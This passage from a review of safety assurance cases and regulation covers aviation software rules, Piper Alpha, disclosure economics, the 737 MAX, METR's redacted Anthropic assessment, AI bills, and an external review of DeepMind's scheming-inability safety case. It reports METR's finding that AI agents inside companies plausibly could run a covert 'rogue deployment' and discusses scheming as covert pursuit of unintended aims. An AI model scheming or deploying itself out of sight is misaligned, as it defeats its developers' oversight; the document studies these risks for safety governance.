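A regulator can also tell builders what to do instead of asking them for an argument. The aircraft software guidelines DO-178C come close to this by listing objectives. As Rushby describes it, engineers turn the system requirements into high-level software requirements, then into more detailed specifications, and finally into code. They must produce evidence that each level is consistent with the one above.

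One set of objectives covers reviews of the high-level software requirements. Rushby reconstructs their purpose as showing that the requirements correctly include everything the system needs from the software and nothing else. Some objectives, such as the one that the requirements be verifiable, are less directly connected to this purpose. He suggests that verifiable requirements give people more reason to trust the reviews, since reviewers can check a clear, testable requirement more reliably than a vague one.

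The regulator can then check whether the builder held each review and produced the required evidence. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cannot itself examine the millions of parts in an airliner, so it appoints specialists called designated engineering representatives to approve technical data under the supervision of an FAA employee. They may be independent or work for the company whose products they check.

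In a 2014 mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson explained why she preferred required procedures. Les Chambers, an engineer who had written a safety case for an underground railway in Asia, had argued that any builder who supplies evidence to a regulator can be selective, whatever the type of regulation. Leveson answered that a builder who has to follow a set process doesn't choose what to show the regulator, so confirmation bias does not arise. She also doubted that the US could find enough regulators able to evaluate an argument, or that its government would pay for them. On this view, an outsider can judge sufficiency fairly easily, because they need to know only whether the builder has completed the required work. Leveson also suspected that some American companies wanted safety cases instead because they hoped to escape existing standards and save money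 on hazard analysis.

Leveson's answer did not address Chambers's further point that the record of a review often shows little about how effective the review was. Peter Ladkin, in another post, asked why the FAA's engineering representatives would be free of a bias that was supposedly so serious elsewhere. A later post, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reports that some companies submit the same case for the same equipment under both aviation rules and safety-case regimes. These are practitioners' impressions rather than studies, but they make it hard to believe that a fixed process eliminates bias. A fixed process does limit one form of bias, because a builder cannot quietly leave out a test that the rules require.

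Supporters of assurance cases also reply that the rules themselves depend on an argument. The committee behind DO-178C must have had reasons for thinking that its objectives were enough, but did not include them in the document. Wilkinson says that prescriptive rules amount to a promise that whoever follows them will be safe, which is as hard to prove as the conclusion of a safety case. An outsider who relies on the rules therefore has to trust the committee's judgement of that argument.

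The missing reasons matter most when technology changes. DO-178C allows builders to use a different method if they can explain how it satisfies the objectives, but that is difficult when the guidelines don't include the reasons for their own methods. Committees also base rules on experience with earlier systems, so they may not foresee new hazards. Rushby reported in 2015 that nobody had traced a serious airliner incident to software that failed to meet its requirements. Some incidents had come from faulty requirements, which DO-178C doesn't cover. The two Boeing 737 Max crashes, which happened later, also involved software that behaved as specified. This record is strong evidence that the rules work for ensuring that software meets its requirements in aircraft much like earlier ones.

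Leveson and Thomas make the same criticism of development standards generally. They say that a more rigorous process does not prevent flawed requirements, and that checklists with questions such as "are the requirements complete?" are essentially useless. Leveson therefore supports required procedures only if they include hazard analysis. Software that erases the pump's count at every restart, for example, could pass every check against a specification that doesn't cover restarts.

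### Piper Alpha

British offshore oil moved in the opposite direction. On 6 July 1988, an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea started an oil fire, which spread when the pipes connecting the platform to the seabed failed. The disaster killed 167 people. TÜV Rheinland (2018) lists some of what had gone wrong. The permit system for maintenance work was inadequate or bypassed, and nobody reviewed the permits when the shift changed. The firewater system was not working, evacuation training was poor, and managers were slow to make decisions.

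Detailed rules had not prevented this. In *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, Zotov (2021) argues that a sensible-looking rule could even do harm. He cites a regulation on firefighting water and says operators would have done much better to concentrate the water they had where it mattered. An operator who writes a safety case for a particular platform can plan for its layout and hazards.

Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations. They included transferring enforcement from the Department of Energy to the HSE, which led to the introduction of offshore safety cases. Wilkinson stresses that Cullen also wanted to keep some detailed rules. He thinks rule-makers could never have kept up with changes in offshore technology, and that rules alone would also have discouraged new safety measures. He rejects the suggestion that safety cases were a favour to industry, since they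 were expensive and gave operators much more responsibility for managing risk.

It is much harder to say whether the change prevented accidents. Zotov writes that major accidents kept recurring in the North Sea until safety cases were introduced, and have ceased since. Leveson's *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) listed offshore oil among industries that had adopted safety cases and had "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson points out that she gave no source, and says the published North Sea figures do not support her. But the figures he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the new regime started, so they can't be used to compare accidents before and after it. Major accidents are also rare, and Cullen's other reforms came at around the same time.

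Wilkinson's better evidence is a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that the safety-case regulations improved the identification and control of hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations in such a structured way before. Views on safety culture were mixed but generally positive, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. The review covered perceived benefits, so it doesn't show that accidents fell. Still, the main benefit it reports is a better search for hazards, which is what Leveson wants.

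### The 2025 method

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, which Richard Hawkins of York published in February 2025, takes Leveson's criticisms seriously and names the same three problems: confirmation bias, cases written after the fact, and paperwork for its own sake. Hawkins thinks changing how people write cases will help more than new notations or software.

Under his method, the builder begins with a claim and treats it as a proposal to be tested. The builder uses Kelly's six steps to write one level of an argument about the system's hazards, then lists serious challenges to that level. The builder can respond to a challenge in five ways: show that it is mistaken, change the system or the argument, give further grounds for confidence, set requirements for how people operate the system, or monitor the system in use. The builder carries out the chosen responses before starting the next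 level. Independent reviewers examine the case at suitable points, and the builder keeps it up to date once the system is in service.

Arguments about staff qualifications and procedures go in a separate part of the case, so they don't obscure the central account of how the system controls each hazard. Arguments about operation are also separate, so design engineers can specify what hospitals must do and hospital staff can go straight to the parts that concern them.

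Hawkins illustrates this with an insulin pump. His top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use", and the list of hazards contains dangerously low blood sugar, dangerously high blood sugar and infection. He then raises five challenges:

| Challenge | Response |
|---|---|
| The design document may not match the pump as manufactured | Argue from the engineers' qualifications, a review of the document and good document control |
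| Someone may modify the pump | Cite tests showing that it is tamper-proof |
| Hospital staff may use it in unplanned ways | Provide a manual and training, and audit how staff use it |
| The list of hazards may be incomplete | Argue that the search for hazards was rigorous, and have users report new ones |
| Earlier pumps have caused allergic reactions | Add the hazard to the list, and a claim to the argument that the pump's makers have dealt with it |

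The allergy example shows how the method can use evidence from earlier pumps to reveal a missing hazard after only one level of the argument, when there may still be time to choose a different material. But the example ends before anyone makes that choice, and none of the five responses changes the pump's design. The method allows design changes, so this is a limit of the example, but an awkward one because the method is meant to influence the system itself.

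The response to the first challenge is also weak. Qualified engineers and careful document control can produce an excellent design document, but neither is evidence that the factory built the pump the document describes. Taking a few finished pumps apart and comparing them with the document would be a better test. Leveson could fairly say that a team following this example would again be collecting paperwork that supports its claim.

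Hawkins's method best addresses her complaint about timing, if teams begin while the design is still open. It does less about confirmation bias, because the people who write each claim also choose the first challenges to it, and they may choose ones they can easily answer. The insulin pump's hazards also come from an existing list, so the quality of the case depends on an earlier search. Builders could use STPA for that search. *Combining GSN and STPA for Safety Arguments*, by Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani, joins STPA to the standard notation for safety cases, so builders can use STPA and still write a safety case.

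Hawkins left it to later work to test his method on more complex systems and to have independent developers test it. The method still needs outsiders who can judge an argument, and Leveson complained in 2014 that her critics were ignoring how few regulators could. Wilkinson's answer to confirmation bias also relies on such people. He says Britain and Australia depend on rigorous challenge from the regulator, and that their offshore regulators have had higher status and better pay than their American counterparts.

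## The view that outsiders need access and independent checks

A regulator can only challenge what it can see. Suppose the infusion pump's manufacturer leaves the technician's note about the zero count out of its assurance case. A hospital could follow every step of the argument, look for defeaters and read every test report in the case without learning about the note, because the manufacturer chose what to include. The hospital might feel safer even though it knew no more about the restart fault than before.

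Some legislators, testing organisations and researchers therefore think that outsiders need access to the system and all the evidence, including failed tests, as well as a well-made argument. They also want an assessor who doesn't answer to the builder. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticises safety claims about AI systems for still resting entirely on evaluations by the companies or by assessors they selected.

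A builder with a good product would seem to have good reason to offer such access without being asked, and economists have worked out when builders will and won't do so.

### The market for lemons

George Akerlof described the basic problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), named after American slang for a bad used car. The seller knows whether a car is a lemon and the buyer doesn't, so the buyer will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price. As they leave the market, the average car gets worse and the price falls further.

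The same thing can happen with pumps. Suppose equal numbers of manufacturers make good, middling and poor pumps, and hospitals can't tell them apart. A good pump is worth £3,000 to a hospital and costs £2,400 to make. A middling one is worth £2,000 and costs £1,600, and a poor one is worth £1,000 and costs £800. A hospital buying at random will pay up to £2,000, the average value. This doesn't cover the cost of a good pump, so the good manufacturers stop selling. The remaining pumps are worth £1,500 on average, which doesn't cover the cost of a middling one either. Only the poor pumps are left, at £1,000 each, although hospitals would have paid enough for all three kinds if they could tell them apart.

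Akerlof noted that guarantees, brand names and licensing can counteract this. They work less well for rare and serious faults. A pump that gives an overdose once in 10,000 restarts may build an excellent reputation before it hurts anyone.

### When buyers read silence as bad news

The good manufacturer's obvious remedy is to show hospitals its test results. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) model this kind of disclosure. In both, sellers can stay silent but can't lie, because buyers can check whatever sellers disclose.

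Suppose the pumps are already built, so each manufacturer wants only the highest price, and publishing the results is free. If nobody published, every pump would sell for £2,000. Manufacturers of good pumps can get £3,000 by publishing, so they do. Hospitals then know that any pump without published results is middling or poor, and will pay only £1,500 for it. Manufacturers of middling pumps can get £2,000 by publishing, so they publish too. Only the poor pumps are left without published results, so hospitals can tell the quality of every pump without a law requiring publication.

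This result depends on hospitals being able to check the claims. If they can't, a poor manufacturer can publish the same favourable results as a good one, so hospitals will ignore both. Every pump then sells for £2,000 again, and if manufacturers have to cover their production costs, the good manufacturers leave the market.

Manufacturers will also stay silent if publishing costs them too much. Suppose the results reveal so much about a pump's design that publishing them loses the manufacturer £1,600 in business to rivals. The manufacturer of a middling pump would keep only £400 if it published, less than the price of a poor pump, so it never publishes. Hospitals know this, so they will pay at least £1,500 for a pump whose manufacturer stays silent. The manufacturer of a good pump would keep only £1,400 if it published, so it stays silent too.

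Finally, hospitals must know that the results exist, a condition that Ronald Dye examined in 1985. If half the manufacturers of each kind never ran the tests, only the good and middling manufacturers that have results publish them. Hospitals pay £1,750 for any other pump, because some of those pumps are good or middling but untested. A manufacturer with poor results therefore gains £750 by withholding them.

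| Conditions | Who publishes honest results | Price of a silent manufacturer's pump |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals can check, publishing is free, and hospitals know that results exist | Good and middling manufacturers | £1,000 |
| Hospitals can't check the results | Publishing makes no difference | £2,000 |
| Publishing costs £1,600 | Nobody | £2,000 |
| Half the manufacturers have no results | Good and middling manufacturers that have results | £1,750 |

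Buyers also have to draw the right conclusion from silence, and they often don't. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports laboratory games in which people who received no information were not suspicious enough, and players with bad news took advantage by saying nothing.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA could demand documents from Boeing, inspect its aircraft and refuse to certify them. It still failed to understand MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both 737 MAX crashes.

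The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some steep manoeuvres. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. In Boeing's first design, it acted only at high speed, when the plane had both a steep angle to the airflow and high g-forces, and it could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, flight tests revealed a similar problem at low speed, where g-forces are lower. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the g-force condition and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. A false reading from a single angle sensor could now set it off, and it could act again after the pilots had corrected it. This happened on two flights, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total.

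Boeing had told the FAA about MCAS years earlier, but as an addition to an existing system that would act only in limited conditions. The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the 2016 change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it. Key certification engineers, and the officials who decided what training pilots needed, told the inspector general that they had not known. Boeing's chief technical pilot had meanwhile asked those training officials to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training officials about the change. (A jury acquitted the only one whom prosecutors charged.)

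The FAA's engineers couldn't treat Boeing's silence as bad news, as people do in the disclosure models, because they didn't know there was anything to disclose. An official who believes the software still moves the tail by 0.6 degrees has no reason to ask for the new figure.

Delegation prolonged this ignorance. The FAA let authorised Boeing employees do certification work on its behalf and gave them more of it as the project went on, eventually 79 of 91 certification plans, according to the inspector general. It used these employees because they knew the aircraft far better than it did, but they were supposed to represent the regulator while Boeing paid their salaries.

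The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the aircraft describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. The committee found that at least four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the session, but found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorised employees who answered said they had perceived undue pressure. At the end of 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose certain safety-critical information and required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf.

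### The redactions in METR's report

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models. In 2026 it spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, investigating how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at about two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed around fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its models free of charge.

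In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. These figures are uncertain. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) points out that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that METR had only restricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

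Readers of the published version can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. METR reports that it could share its broadest conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement in interpreting the evidence as well as its honesty.

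An earlier document shows how much difference access can make. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's public risk report in August stated that AI had sped up the company's research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. In a private version given to METR, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. Readers of the two versions could easily form different ideas of how close the company was to a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning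 threshold.

The redactions led to a dispute with the British Parliament. On 27 November Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the complete assessment. Pip White, who heads the company's British and Irish operations, refused on 4 December. White (2026) says the missing information is commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers move faster, but accepts that leaving it out "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". White calls this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

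Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but said Anthropic could still show it privately to a committee whose job is to scrutinise AI. He added that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. If the evidence would help rivals automate their own research, publishing it could worsen the problem METR was studying. But a company with something to hide could give the same reason, so outsiders can't infer much from the redactions. The hospital has the same difficulty when publishing costs £1,600, because neither good nor poor manufacturers publish. Because METR had the right to disclose the redactions, outsiders at least know that the evidence exists.

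Byrne's second request is sensible because a confidential copy reveals much less to rivals than a published one. It would also give the evidence a second reader who doesn't need Anthropic's permission to criticise it. But MPs would probably need expert help to interpret the evidence, and everyone else would have to trust the committee, which is the regress O'Neill described.

### What the Commons committee recommends

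Nine days before Byrne's first letter, his committee had published a report on why Britain shouldn't depend on this kind of cooperation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's AI safety arrangements. They include the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims and the lack of pre-release evidence that a model is safe.

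The committee lists these as separate gaps, and closing only one would leave a problem. A company could produce evidence before every release and still be the only party to have examined it. An independent group could do an excellent review, but only after millions of people had begun to use the model. A late review is worse for models whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies. The MPs treat irreversible release as a separate gap.

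The committee also found no statutory power to access models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, tests models from the leading companies, but it isn't a regulator. The committee says that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the government's assessment of a model differs from the company's. This last gap matters because a company could still release a model after an inspector found a serious fault in it. The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to make the final decisions about which risks are acceptable, although Britain hasn't yet defined them.

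Voluntary access has produced useful work. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how the organisation examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier that year, using access the companies gave voluntarily. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without people knowing.

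But companies set the terms of voluntary access and can withdraw it. Ross Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) covered September reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. White's December letter nonetheless describes a continuing partnership with the institute.

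A British law would have limited reach because, as the committee acknowledges, most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Britain could make access a condition of selling a model there, but a company might then release the model somewhere else first. The committee also wants an international convention on AI safety and better protection for whistleblowers, who give outsiders a form of access that the builder doesn't control. The committee's inquiry opened with testimony from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

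### American proposals and California's law

Most of the leading developers outside China are American, so access laws in the United States would matter more. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ mainly in who checks a model and what the checkers compare it with.

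The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before any deployment, internal or external, and would require models to meet government standards. Internal deployment matters because, long before the public sees a model, a company can use it to speed up its own research, as METR found at Anthropic. The MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model before release. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and has no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would instead rely on independent verification organisations for testing.

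California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, already requires large developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. In the model report, they must say how far outside evaluators took part, but they don't have to use any. They may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security. If they do, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. This is close to the arrangement METR had with Anthropic, and a reader in California could end up in the same position as Byrne.

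| Measure | Who checks | Power over release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary can block a model |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Independent verification organisations | The government can block a dangerous model |
| SB 53 (in force) | The company, with outside evaluators if it chooses; the state receives incident reports | None, but the state can seek fines |

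Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend California's approach as a way to learn about risks before choosing stricter rules. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they have much of the expertise, and lets government bodies verify what they say. The arrangement currently relies much more on trust than on verification, and Singer and colleagues concede that the state still needs to become better at evaluation and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

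Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills, but most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law, a very long time at the current pace of AI development. None of the three had passed by early December 2026. Celeste Maloy, SAFE's Republican sponsor, says the bill brings in "an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

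### Secrets and security

Companies object that outside inspection puts their trade secrets at risk. This is a good argument against publishing everything, but a weaker one against confidential inspection, because aviation and medicines regulators routinely handle confidential designs and data, and the law can punish officials who leak them. A secret that consists of a simple idea is harder to protect. An evaluator who learns which training method worked will still know it after joining a rival, so access rules may also need to restrict where evaluators work next.

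Security is the more serious concern for AI. Anyone who can copy a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and a detailed account of how those safeguards fail would help an attacker. Each person given access is another whom a thief could bribe or hack. Evaluators who work on the company's premises and computers, as SAFE proposes, would create less of this risk than those who take copies away. But they would also work alongside the people they check, as Boeing's authorised employees did, although the government would pay the evaluators.

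### Who pays the auditor

In December 2026 the White House announced that the leading AI companies would hire outside auditors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the deadline as 31 December. An auditor hired by a company has a reason to please it, because the auditor may lose the next contract after a harsh report. A company can also look for a lenient auditor.

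Good evidence for independent checks comes from Gujarat in India, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) randomly assigned some plants to a system in which auditors were chosen at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. Later, the auditors also earned more for accurate readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things together, it can't show how much of the improvement came from paying auditors centrally. Measurements of chimney smoke are also much easier to repeat than judgments about whether an AI model is dangerous.

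The Federation of American Scientists proposes something similar for AI, a clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators and provide them with independent funding. Evaluators can also depend on a company for access. METR took no fee from Anthropic, but it needed the company's permission to enter, had to accept its redactions, and will need permission again if it wants to return. METR (2026) still found that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic let it back in. But an evaluator with a legal right of entry wouldn't have to rely on the company's willingness to readmit it.

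### Access without an argument

Even a well-paid, independent auditor with access to everything has to decide what to look at. METR spent about half a person-year (two and a half staff for eleven weeks). The Darlington reactor's assessors needed about a hundred times as much work, even though the reactor's software was far smaller than a modern AI model and was written by people who could explain each line. An auditor who receives all of a company's files and nothing else has much the same problem as the hospital with four thousand pages of test logs.

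Supporters of assurance cases can reply that access makes a written argument more necessary. An auditor can learn from the argument which claims the builder is relying on, then use access to test the most important ones and to look for evidence that the builder left out.

The 737 MAX supports this reply. Suppose the FAA had held an assurance case containing the claim that MCAS never moves the stabiliser by more than 0.6 degrees at a time, and the case had shown that the decisions about hazards and pilot training depended on that claim. Boeing's change to 2.5 degrees would have made the claim false, and anyone who noticed could have traced which decisions to revisit. Boeing might have failed to update the case, just as it failed to send the FAA documents about the change. But the FAA's flight-test staff knew that the software had changed, and could have spotted the outdated claim if their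 job had included checking the case against the aircraft.

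## Whether writing and reviewing a case finds real gaps

Supporters of assurance cases expect writing and reviewing one to expose what the builders don't know. Critics such as Leveson expect the finished case's tidy structure to hide those gaps, and cite the Nimrod aircraft as an example.

Supporters and critics both have examples, but an example can't show what would have happened without the case. Suppose a pump has a serious fault that its makers haven't noticed. If the supporters are right, a team that writes a case is more likely to find the fault than a similar team that spends the same hours on other safety work, and a reviewer who reads the case is more likely to find it than one who reads only the same test reports. If the critics are right, the case doesn't help the team or the reviewer find the fault, and reading it makes the reviewer more confident in a faulty pump.

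Testing these predictions requires confirmed faults and a comparison group that worked without an assurance case. The main studies so far have neither.

### What people who write cases say

In *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018) describe interviews with nine people who had between six and 25 years' experience. Two were software developers, two were safety analysts, two assessed systems for a US federal agency, two were university researchers and one was a research engineer. They named four benefits, and later rated how important each one was:

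| Benefit | People who mentioned it | Average importance out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating the safety argument | 7 | 3.86 |
| Making the team think more rigorously about safety | 3 | 3.86 |
| Arguing for new systems that no regulation covers yet | 2 | 3.71 |
| Diagrams that are easy to understand | 4 | 3.14 |

Only the second benefit is about finding gaps. Both developers and one of the analysts mentioned it. The analyst described the moment of discovery: "Oh. That's the assumption. But do we have evidence that it is true?" This is what Kelly and his colleagues would predict, and it comes from someone who does the work. But these are only reports of a benefit. Measuring it would require counting the faults people found this way and estimating how many they would have found anyway.

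The sample probably favoured the method too. Cheng and colleagues sent invitations to 45 people, drawn from their own contacts and from those who attended software safety conferences, and 36 did not take part. (The averages in the table fit seven people having answered the survey, not nine.)

The same people also had many complaints. They rated the difficulty of finding their way around a large case as the most serious, followed by the difficulty of keeping it up to date when the software changes and the special skill needed to write a convincing argument. Some also shared Leveson's worry that manufacturers can overlook or omit aspects of safety because they choose what to argue. Seven of the nine advised starting the case early in development. Cheng and colleagues note that the literature often gives this advice but few projects follow it.

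NASA sponsored two wider reviews. In the first, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) classified twelve uses of assurance cases from a range of industries and surveyed the methods for evaluating them. The same three researchers then took up the question of whether the method works, in *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (2017). According to Habli and colleagues, they extracted seven claims about assurance cases:

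- They succeed where they are suitable.
- They are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone.
- They allocate responsibility better.
- They organise information more effectively.
- They can handle modern certification problems.
- They offer an efficient route to certification.
- They give builders a practical way to show that they took due care.

The first claim is hard to test, since a supporter could call any failure unsuitable. The second comes closest to saying that cases find gaps, but writers can make a document more comprehensive without learning anything new. Habli and colleagues add that the 2017 review relied entirely on published literature, little of it systematic, and on what interviewees said about their own work.

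*Software Assurance of Autonomous Spacecraft Control* reports on a single project, in which a team wrote an assurance case for software that engineers were adding to a CubeSat, a type of small satellite. Working on the case led the assurance team to choose a method of hazard analysis designed for interactions between pieces of software. The satellite's software engineers found it useful to discuss the argument in small pieces, but they did not adopt assurance cases for their formal reviews. By this account, the team used the case to decide where to look for problems, then looked for them with the hazard analysis. Leveson might accept this use of a case, but she could still ask whether the team needed one to see that new software might interfere with existing software.

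### Two reviewers and three safety arguments

There is better evidence about reviewing a case than about writing one, because reviewers list the problems they find. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) looked for faulty reasoning in real safety arguments. They found eight public ones and chose three that people without expert knowledge of the systems could follow. One supported a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them. Another argued that a layer of clay in Switzerland could safely hold radioactive waste for ten million years. The third concerned the safety of European airspace under a single traffic organisation. Two of the researchers read each argument separately, then agreed on which of their objections were sound.

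| Argument | Pages reviewed | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Agreed total | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft separation | 9 | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| Waste repository | 22 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| European airspace | 2 | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |

The most common error, with 16 instances, was supporting a claim with irrelevant reasons. For example, one claim in the aircraft separation argument was that there was enough evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Three of the four reasons given for it were only that somebody had specified various parts of the training. Another ten errors involved ambiguous or misleading language. Key evidence was missing in five places. For example, the waste repository argument included a claim that uncertainties had been treated conservatively, with nothing to support it.

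One of the errors, which both reviewers noticed, could matter a great deal in practice. The airspace study argued that the whole airspace would be safe because each region would be, but did not consider what happens when controllers hand an aircraft over from one region to the next.

They agreed on little else. Only eight of the 45 errors in the agreed totals were found by both reviewers. Part of the difference comes from how the errors were counted, because the aircraft separation argument repeated one bad inference 15 times and reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few. Counting that inference once leaves 31 distinct errors. A found 24 of them and B found 12, including five that both found.

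Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from how many animals turn up in two separate catches, and the same calculation gives a rough idea of what both reviewers missed:

24 × 12 / 5 ≈ 58

By this estimate, there were about 27 errors that neither A nor B found. The figure is very uncertain because it assumes all the errors were equally easy to find. The true number is higher if some errors were obvious to everyone, and lower if A and B were looking for different things. Either way, a hospital that relied on one reviewer could easily miss a serious problem that another would have caught.

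Critics can say that the people who wrote these arguments out in full still overlooked dozens of flaws, and supporters can reply that two outsiders found those flaws in a few pages because the arguments were explicit. Greenwell and colleagues set out to examine the reasoning rather than the safety of the systems, so the flaws don't show that the systems were unsafe. Two of the three documents were also preliminary.

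The reviewers combined their findings with five existing lists of fallacies to make a checklist for other reviewers. It contains 33 fallacies in eight groups, including ignoring available counter-evidence and assuming that a whole system has the same properties as its parts. They left out wishful thinking because they thought nobody would state it explicitly in a safety argument.

### The external review of DeepMind's safety case

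*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more thorough review of a case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 about its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model was safe because it lacked the capability to cause harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. This is called an inability argument.

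The argument has two branches. The first is that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, such as how the company is using it. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, because it did badly on tests of both.

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. Robin Bloomfield, who helped develop Assurance 2.0, was one of the authors, so they were trying out a method in which he had an interest. They worked from DeepMind's paper, its general safety framework and its published description of the model. DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft, but they saw no unpublished evidence. After some background reading on Assurance 2.0, they proceeded as follows:

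1. Each reviewer read the case alone and wrote down any doubts.
2. The team examined the purpose and scope of the case and checked its logic.
3. They drew their own model of the system and worked out how it might cause severe harm.
4. They weighed the test results, checked the cited literature and looked for counterexamples.
5. They wrote three countercases, each arguing that DeepMind had not justified an important part of its conclusion.

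Many of the gaps the reviewers found were missing definitions. DeepMind's diagram includes the claim that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the paper never defines severe harm, so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in one incident. The case covers "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or by Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It is also unclear whether "the model" includes the tools, memory and monitoring software around it. The reviewers' own diagram of such a system has eleven components, and they say DeepMind's tests examined only one.

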